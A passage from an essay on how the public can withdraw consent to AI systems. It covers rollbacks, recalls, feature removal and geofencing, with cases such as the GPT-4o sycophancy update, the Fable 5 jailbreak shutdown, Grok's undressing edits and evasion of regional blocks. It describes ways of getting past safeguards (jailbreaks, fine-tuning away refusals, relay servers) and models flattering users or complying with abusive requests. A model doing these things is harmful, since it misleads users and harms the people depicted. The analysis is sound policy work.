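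Reversing the burden of proof would help, so that permission lapses on a fixed date unless the developer shows that the model is still within its limits. Doubtful measurements would then count against renewing permission. Developers would object, with some justification, that a vague test could stop a harmless product, so the community and the developer would have to agree beforehand on what evidence is needed.

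Companies can also rewrite their own triggers. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports, and Calvin complains that its current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei's case for flexibility has some force here, since thresholds written before a model exists will often turn out to be badly drawn. But moving a trigger that people have consented to changes what they agreed to, so the developer should have to ask again, just as the Forest Stewardship Council lets a community reconsider when a company changes its plans.

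Consent to an exit matters only if leaving still helps. A hosted model can at least stop answering when it reaches a trigger. With published weights there may be no exit to offer, and some harms, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, would be done before any trigger went off. In those cases people would have to rely on the limits alone, and if they didn't trust the limits, they could refuse effectively only before the release.

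## Can a model on its developer's servers be taken back?

A developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o in April 2025, and Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

Software on the developer's servers adds a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions for the model, to each question and sends both to a machine that holds a copy of the model's weights. With some models, classifiers also check the question and the answer, and can block either.

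The developer can rewrite the system prompt or tighten a classifier without changing the weights. It can also replace the model by directing requests to different weights.

A developer usually starts by running a new version on a few machines and sending a small share of users to it. The developer compares their reactions with everyone else's in an A/B test, then moves the remaining users across. A rollback moves users back to the old version, so the developer must have kept the old weights and have enough machines to run them. Users may not notice either change, because the name on the screen often stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

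Many customers use a model through a cloud company. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, announced two ways to use Fable 5. On Amazon Bedrock, the customer's data stays within AWS's infrastructure. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the service and AWS handles billing and sign-in. Anthropic can't withdraw a model from Bedrock unless AWS acts.

Customers also build the model into their own products. Microsoft announced Fable 5 on its cloud service, Foundry, where it powered agents in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Programmers chose it from a menu in their editing software. In company accounts, an administrator first had to switch Fable 5 on and accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days (GitHub, 2026). This step is the closest thing to prior consent anywhere in the chain, but the administrator gives it on behalf of colleagues.

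When a model becomes unavailable, a product that offers several is disrupted less than one built around a single model, because its users can switch. On 16 July 2026 a fault at GitHub's supplier caused errors in Fable 5 for about four and a half hours, affecting 31% of requests at its peak. Copilot users could avoid the errors by picking another model, according to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026).

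### From usage limits to full shutdown

Switching a model off is the bluntest of many options. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of correction that a developer could make, alone or in combination, if a model proved dangerous after release. The approach comes from cybersecurity teams, who plan their response to a break-in before it happens.

| Correction | Examples | Effect on ordinary users |
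|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block abusers, or serve only an approved list | None, or complete loss of access |
| Limiting frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | Slower work, queues |
| Restricting abilities | Filter answers, shorten the model's memory | Some tasks fail |
| Restricting uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off web browsing | Some products stop working |
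| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, power it off, delete it | Everything built on it stops |

A developer could, for example, cap everyone's prompts except those from emergency services. Most of the work comes beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle who decides, what evidence triggers a correction and what customers will use instead, and to write contracts that tell customers access may end. Once the developer has repaired the model, outsiders may check the repair before the model returns. The scheme covers only models that developers control access to. O'Brien and colleagues consider the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models.

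They also expected companies to hesitate to shut a model down. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. A company whose model runs inside thousands of products risks losing customers to competitors if it does the same, and in some industries a sudden stop could cause deaths.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined what AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google document about off-switches. Ansari defines an off-switch to include limiting or suspending a customer's access, retiring a model version with notice, and closing the whole platform in a catastrophe. All four companies offer these controls only in part. Anthropic, for instance, publishes the steps it takes to slow, suspend and then end access for customers who break its rules, and OpenAI announces retirements in advance. None of the companies'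 measures that Ansari lists clearly covers a catastrophe.

These procedures are for misbehaving customers and old models. People withdrawing their consent would need a procedure for a current model whose customers have done nothing wrong. Ansari still rates the off-switch as usable today, but only if the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates it inadequate against an unwilling operator with a state's resources.

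Companies' safety frameworks are often vaguer. One mentions rolling back a model and, "as a last resort", removing it from the market, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults it for not specifying what would trigger removal. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examined what leading developers publish about models they use internally. It found a named authority for expanding a model's use but none for reducing it. Someone may well have that authority without being named publicly, but outsiders would not know whom to ask.

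### Rollback: the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began moving ChatGPT users to an updated GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised could endanger mental health. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the update supported delusions.

OpenAI had not announced the update, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Over the weekend its staff monitored usage and feedback, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. On Tuesday the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the old version back and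 that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Most users therefore had the faulty version for three or four days. The switch took about one day, and OpenAI spent most of the remaining time discovering the problem.

OpenAI had tested the update before launch. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally had good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

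Users' approval was probably also part of the cause. During training, a model receives scores for its answers, and the update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the new score and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

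The test group's clicks favoured the version that OpenAI then had to withdraw, which is a problem for anyone who would measure consent by clicks. Liking an assistant in a brief trial is poor evidence that people would want it to encourage their worst ideas for months. OpenAI promised that bad behaviour could block a launch even if the numbers looked good, and that it would announce subtle updates too. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates, which would give volunteers a choice, but everyone else would still get the finished update without one.

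### Recall: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that diverted requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

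Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, told US officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. At least five other companies had also called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 1 p.m. in Washington, they gave it 90 minutes, according to a source at the company.

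The formal order, an export control directive, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

At 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (Pingoru, *Amazon Web Services incident*, 2026). GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) called the shutdown an unprecedented recall.

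Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, but the withdrawal disrupted users. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that sessions already under way began to fail, while new requests fell back to a substitute. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reported that businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their daily work stopped mid-task.

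### Was the jailbreak serious?

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit code, including Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what normal defenders ask.

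Officials disagreed, and one told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none matched Mythos. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access itself. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the government disclosed no specific finding.

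The public evidence favours Anthropic, although nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from someone it showed the report to. O'Brien and colleagues imagined a full shutdown in a scenario where users were extracting a process for developing airborne rabies faster than the company could patch its filters. Nothing published about the June jailbreak suggests it was nearly that serious. The best argument for the government is that it had about a day to judge whether a small flaw in the safeguards might lead to a larger one, and a hacker could do a lot of damage during a longer review.

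The two sides also had no agreed scale for judging a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. A score on such a scale could serve as a trigger for stopping deployment that people might agree to before a release, but so far the companies that would have to stop are writing the scale.

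### The return

Switching the models off took hours, and bringing both back took nearly three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. This was the approved list from O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit, except that the government helped decide who was on it. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

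In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. By the company's figures, it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably benign. Ending the dispute therefore inconvenienced programmers who had no part in it.

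Anthropic said that when the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead, but this does not happen everywhere. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that when the model was given medical questions through a programming interface, its safeguards refused 1,945 of them, and none went to the older model. On a test of rare-disease diagnosis, the safeguards refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions. Claude Marketplaces, a digest for developers, explains that Anthropic's software kits include code for passing refused requests to another model, while programs that call the interface directly have to handle refusals themselves. Some customers therefore have a fallback only if they build it.

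Access through cloud platforms returned more unevenly. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised to re-enable AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". On 1 July the Japanese reseller Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found the model listed in five Bedrock regions, up from two before the shutdown, but only one route, through data centres in the United States, worked. A global route returned errors, and a third interface returned a message that the model did not exist. Classmethod could not establish why. GitHub announced the same day that Copilot users had access to Fable 5 again (post reproduced by TraeAI, 2026).

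Perez sees the staged return of access as a structured reopening that depended on evidence, something current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit. The order in which access returned looks sensible, but the public could check little of the evidence because the government never published the directive or its reasons.

### What made these withdrawals quick?

Both companies still had control of their models. The weights of Fable 5 were on Anthropic's servers or those of cloud partners, who cut access when Anthropic asked. It helped that the request followed a government order. Without one, a partner that doubted the developer's reasons, or had promised its own customers uninterrupted service, might have taken longer.

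Users also had an acceptable model to go back to. For GPT-4o this was the version from the week before, and for Fable 5 it was Opus 4.8, which was weaker but good enough for much of the same work. But an older version is no use as a fallback if it has the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw several versions at once. If Anthropic was right that Opus 4.8 could do everything in Amazon's report, moving users to it removed none of the danger that prompted the order.

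Finally, Fable 5 and the GPT-4o update had each been available for only a few days. The June shutdown still interrupted people's work, but few businesses can have reorganised around a model in three days. People are more likely to take back their consent after living with a system for a year or two, when schools, offices and other software may depend on it. OpenAI met far more resistance from users when it later retired GPT-4o altogether than when it withdrew the update. As with dams and mines, being able to withdraw a system quickly and easily early on is weak evidence that the same will be possible later.

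### Who decided?

The people affected did not use a right to withdraw consent in either case. ChatGPT's users complained and OpenAI listened, but it was free to keep the update. The June decision involved a cloud company, the US government and Anthropic, and none of them asked the people using Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions. The European Union had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, after weeks of talks. When it lost the model along with everyone else, the European Commission's spokesman said the Commission would "take note" and was assessing the matter, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026).

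The model's return was no more consensual than its shutdown. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and to share information about jailbreaks. Users learned the new terms when the service came back, and people who wanted the model to stay off had no way to object.

Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional power to stop the system, while cases involving physical harms and AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The proportions are approximate because two language models sorted the incidents, but the pattern fits hosted chatbots well. Anthropic could have taken the same steps on 12 June at the request of a parliament or a citizens' assembly, but neither had the power to order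 them.

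## What does withdrawing a single feature achieve?

Many people who object to an AI product object to one thing it does and would keep the rest. The Forest Stewardship Council's guidelines allow for partial refusal, so a community can turn down a logging road and still agree to tree planting. The developer of a hosted model can try to respect a partial refusal by removing the function people object to. But few of an AI model's abilities are separate from the others in the way that a logging road is separate from tree planting.

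### Three ways to remove a function

The simplest way to withdraw a feature is to remove a tool or a button. A chatbot usually can't browse the web, run code or edit a photo unless the software around the model gives it access, and the developer can take that access away. Rewording a request won't bring the function back, because the model has nothing left to call. But if people can also reach the same function through a phone app, a website or another company's product, the developer has to remove it there too.

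Filtering leaves the function in place and uses classifiers to block requests or answers that look like the forbidden use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges in a report on safeguards that stricter filters block more harmless requests, as Fable 5's added classifier did with programmers' requests. Filters can also miss a forbidden task if someone splits it into harmless-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts.

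Retraining changes the model itself. Most often the developer trains it to refuse certain requests, which leaves the underlying ability in place. According to the Forum, retraining on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo this. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it unless the developer offers that service, but they can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request. A more ambitious method, unlearning, tries to delete the knowledge. So far a modest amount of further training can often restore it, and the model may also work out the missing part from related things it still knows. Leaving the material out of the training data removes the knowledge more thoroughly, but it requires training a new model, and users can still supply the missing information themselves.

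Removed abilities resurface because they overlap with ones the model keeps. An image editor that can turn a coat into a raincoat can also turn it into a bikini, and probably no part of the model does only the latter. To be confident of removing the ability to make bikinis, the developer would have to give up much of the ability to make raincoats.

### Grok's image editing

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which at the time also owned the social network X. Users could ask Grok's account on X to alter a photo of somebody else, and it posted the result publicly. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and children. Interest surged after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put Grok's output at more than 4.4 million images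 in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the non-profit AI Forensics, analysed more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53%. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that 65%, or about three million, were sexual.

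The last two differ mostly because the Center also counted men and children. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. The Center counted swimwear and underwear as sexual, so some of these images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

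The company limited the feature in two steps, first restricting image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers on 8 January. The number of images fell sharply, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok app still made images for free. The British prime minister's office complained that X had merely turned the abuse into a premium service.

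On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user anywhere. X would also block the generation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by the German broadcaster DW. A woman's protection from newly generated images therefore depended on the law where the person making them was, or appeared to be, rather than where she lived.

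### Did the limits hold?

The restrictions worked best in public. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account then ignored most requests to put women in bikinis, although it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and the website kept producing sexual images in private.

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters posed as users with bad intentions. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 prompts, and in 31 of those cases the reporters had told it that the person pictured was vulnerable or would be humiliated. In a later round it complied with 29 of 43 prompts, according to the security company Malwarebytes. With so few prompts, the drop from 82% to 67% could be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts, which suggests that much tighter limits were feasible,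 though it doesn't prove that their filters would stop a determined user.

A reporter for The Verge also got Grok to undress him in photos he uploaded to the app, its chat window on X and the website, which didn't require an account (ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026)). In April, according to NewsX, NBC News found dozens of new sexualised deepfakes of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. That is far fewer than in January, but outsiders could count the January images only because Grok posted them publicly. Nobody outside the company can count the images people make in private, so some of the abuse may have moved out of sight rather than stopped.

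### What regulators did

Several countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, blocked Grok, and others opened investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a case a week later. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with each other, but generally not those a chatbot makes for one person. If those images are pornographic, the service must check users' ages. X's new limits had stopped at nearly the same boundary, so making images privately fell outside both the company's block and the main British law.

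Neither case had produced a decision by early December. Ofcom planned its own tests of Grok on X for February and March. In October, it narrowed its case to illegal content and made no finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to have the site blocked. On the European case, Suzanne Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that X's three annual risk reports to the Commission never assessed Grok. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

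### Character.AI's age limit

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters, many of them invented by its users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose "open-ended" chat, meaning free conversation with a character, by 25 November. Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower in stages (Fortune (2025)).

Bloomberg's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the ban to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits over harm to children. One of the cases behind the ban was the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to one of the characters.

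Character.ai replaced chat for teenagers with activities that left less room for conversation. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes Stories, an illustrated format in which users pick the characters and choose how the plot develops. Teenagers could also still make videos and streams. The company began removing chat in the United States on 24 November, then extended the removal to other countries.

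Because adults kept the feature, Character.AI had to know which users were children. The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reported that the company had built a model to estimate a user's age, partly from the characters they chose to talk to, and planned to use an outside verification company as well. Such estimates can be wrong, since a 16-year-old may prefer characters that adults like, and an adult who enjoys school stories may look like a child. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals and switched its models off for everybody. Character.AI could hardly do that, because chat was its main product.

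Child safety advocates praised the decision, but within a day Bloomberg's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks. Evidence since then is thin. Australia's eSafety Commissioner tells parents that open-ended chat for under-18s ended on 25 November. A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that the service does not verify ages and that anyone can enter a false date of birth. The guide is undated and describes the ban as still in progress, so it may be out of date. Neither source reports a test with a child's account, the obvious way to check whether the ban works. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, so good figures may never appear.

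### How the two withdrawals compare

| | Grok | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | First limit eight days after the surge began, main block six days later | Four weeks from announcement to cut-off, about a year after the lawsuits started to mount |
| Who demanded it | People in the pictures, campaigners, governments | Bereaved and worried families, lawmakers |
| Who checked it | Journalists, non-profits and Ofcom | Almost nobody in public |
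| Harm already done | Promise to delete some posts | Left mostly to the courts |

xAI was quicker, but Character.AI removed more of what people had objected to, at least for the children it identified correctly. The slower pace also had a point. A teenager who relied on a character for company could wind down over a few weeks, whereas nobody needed notice before losing the power to undress strangers.

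Outsiders have also had trouble checking X. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh complains that X blocked the group's research into AI-generated sexual images. Marsh also found posts on X advertising the same service in general terms, and argues that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. Blocking Grok completely would not have removed those posts.

Neither company did much about harm that had already happened. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X promised to remove posts showing nudity without the subject's consent or the sexual abuse of children. That wording may not cover images in which Grok put women in bikinis or underwear, which were a large part of the complaint. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote under such a picture on 5 January, asking for its immediate removal. In June, WIRED found that Grok was still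 hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and the links disappeared only after its report (International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)). Character.AI's change protected future users, but families who had already lost a child still had to go to court.

### When is it an answer to a partial refusal?

Open-ended chat was fairly easy to withdraw. Character.AI could remove the chat window and offer something else, and a child could then reach the characters only by passing for an adult. The weak point was the age check, and by improving it the company could have given parents who accepted the service but refused the chats roughly what they asked for. The teenagers, some of whom presumably wanted to keep chatting, did not get to decide.

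Grok's paywall did not address the objections of the people in the photos, to whom it made no difference whether the person requesting the image had a subscription. The country blocks had the same defect, since a picture made where it is legal can be shared anywhere. Both measures changed who could use the function but left it running. The worldwide block on editing came closer to withdrawing it, but covered only one of several ways to reach the function and relied on a filter that could miss leotards.

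xAI had a more complete option, which was to stop Grok editing any photo of a person, on every route, until its filters passed an outside test. The objection is that this would also have taken away harmless edits that nobody had refused. That is a real cost, and a company that removes too much isn't respecting a partial refusal either. But when somewhere between 41% and 65% of the images are sexualised, a few weeks without the feature seems a small price. Blocking too much is also easier to put right, because the developer can restore a harmless edit later but can't take back a picture that has spread.

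Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Because consent must now come first, the person no longer has to find the image and object to it. Providers must have adequate safeguards before they put a system on the European market (Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

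The wording may still not cover many of January's bikini pictures. Enforcement has also barely begun. A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). X can remove this feature and still be a social network, but a site built for nudification would have to close.

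## Can geofencing keep an AI system out of a place that refuses it?

A geofence restricts access to a system based on the user's presumed location or nationality. It can stop most people in a country from using a hosted model, although some will get around almost any block. It does much less to limit what people in other countries do with the same model.

### How does a provider know where a user is?

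A server receives a request over the internet and has to infer where the sender is. Providers can use several signals, alone or together.

| Signal | What it shows | Where it goes wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection reaches the internet | Roaming phones and company networks can appear to be in another country | Very low, since users do nothing |
| Payment card | Country of the bank that issued it | Migrants and travellers; free users have no card | Low, unless free users need a card too |
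| Phone number | Country that issued it | People keep their numbers when they move | A text message, and an account tied to a number |
| App store country | Country of the user's store account | Does not cover the website or apps already installed | Low, but depends on Apple and Google |
| Identity document | Who the person is, sometimes their nationality | Does not show where they are now | Slow and intrusive; excludes people without papers |
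| Device location | Position, often to within metres | Users can refuse to share it, and devices can report it wrongly | The company learns where everyone is |

Geofencing relies mostly on internet addresses because checking them requires no action from the user. An address usually identifies the right country but is much less reliable for a province or a town, so this method could hardly keep a chatbot out of a community the size of Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation. To do that, the provider would need device location, and would have to track everybody near the boundary to exclude the people inside it.

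Combining signals reduces one kind of error and increases another. Suppose a provider checks six signals, and each one independently places 1% of foreign users in the refusing country by mistake. If the provider blocks anyone whom at least one signal places there, it shuts out about 6% of foreign users, or about six million out of 100 million. If it blocks only people whom all six signals place there, it shuts out almost no foreign users, but a single wrong signal lets a resident in.

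Strict checks can also defeat the purpose of a refusal. Italy and South Korea restricted chatbots to protect personal data, but a provider that enforced such a restriction strictly would have to collect passports, which contain personal data.

### Why couldn't Anthropic check nationality?

An official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the US order of June 2026 came from the Commerce Department. The order barred foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever they were, so knowing a user's location did not help enforce it. It applied to a French engineer in California but not to an American on holiday in France.

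Anthropic was already checking some identity documents. In April TechRadar reported that users would need a passport or driving licence for "certain capabilities", and that some worried about what would happen to their data. An outside firm, Persona, collects the document and a selfie. Anthropic says it can look at these records, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy the images or train models on them.

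These checks covered only a few uses, and a driving licence often does not show nationality. A foreign passport might not have settled the matter either, since US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. Business customers were also difficult to check, because the account belongs to the company and Anthropic may know nothing about the employee using it.

The order also took effect at once. Letting in even one foreign national would have violated it, and cutting off Americans was legal, so the safe course was to cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they now need controls on users' nationality. A country's refusal would be much easier to comply with if it gave a month's notice and excluded people by location instead of nationality.

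### Italy's ChatGPT block

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT. It found no legal basis for OpenAI to collect and store personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Users in Italy regained access in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

The block was sudden and affected only Italy, so its effects could be estimated by comparison with other countries. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Monash University economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) tracked more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They measured the change from the four working days before the block to the first four after it, and compared Italy's change with that in the other countries. Anything that affected all four countries equally, such as the approach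 of Easter, should cancel out.

An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that output fell by about 50%. That figure covers only the chance that a developer who listed an employer or other organisation published a software release on a given day, which fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%. The fall lasted two working days. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and no measure changed significantly among developers who listed no organisation.

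The 2024 paper, which replaces this one and uses a much larger sample, found no significant fall in overall output. Italian developers did close fewer "issues" (reported bugs and tasks). On an average day 1.4% of developers closed one, and the block reduced that share by about 0.45 percentage points. Less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, or that ChatGPT had been distracting them.

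ChatGPT was four months old at the time, and programmers still had other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot. The study also covers only public projects over a few days. It is weak evidence about what a country would lose today by refusing a model that can do a programmer's work for hours at a time.

On the first working day of the block, Italian Google searches for software that can get around geographic blocks rose by 52 points on a 100-point index, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Some people may have searched without using the software, but use of one anonymity tool also rose by about 9%. Many employers forbid such software on their computers and networks, so the block probably worked better in offices than at home.

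The Garante's block got results even though it leaked. The regulator wanted OpenAI to change how it handled data, and OpenAI responded within four weeks. The block served as leverage in a negotiation, as did the Indigenous peoples' withdrawal from the UN forest programme in Panama, and for that it only had to do the company some harm.

### When the provider won't cooperate

OpenAI cooperated with the Garante, but the Chinese company DeepSeek was less willing to do so when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. According to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), DeepSeek's operators said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

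The companies had already removed the app from the Italian app stores. The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records that the website still worked that day, apart from a limit on new registrations that DeepSeek blamed on "large-scale" malicious attacks. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reported soon afterwards that people who had already installed the app could still use it.

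South Korea got a similar block with less conflict. DeepSeek agreed to pause downloads while it worked with the data protection regulator, and its apps disappeared from the Korean stores on 15 February (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025). The website stayed open there too (Apostol, *DeepSeek Apps Suspended in South Korea Until They Comply with Data Protection*). The regulator found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data and prompts without permission when it launched there. Downloads resumed on 28 April (Reuters, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025).

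Both blocks stopped new installations but did not affect existing users. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so people could run the model without the company's servers. If a provider won't cooperate, a government can order internet companies to block its website, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok, but people get around those blocks too.

### Resold access

The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both bar the use of their models in China. In September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from barred countries were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries elsewhere. It extended its ban to majority Chinese-owned businesses, wherever they were based. An executive put the lost revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms*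 (2025). Few developers would give up that much revenue to enforce another country's refusal.

A year later, unofficial resellers were doing a large trade. *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026) reports that within eight days the security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 servers relaying requests from users in China to American models, and that the count later passed 80,000. The model's developer sees only the relay, not the customers behind it. Several people can share one server, and nobody has published a good estimate of the number of users.

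Resellers of American AI advertise openly and take payment in yuan (Feldman, 2026, *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*). In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude, an occupant told The Information (*How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*).

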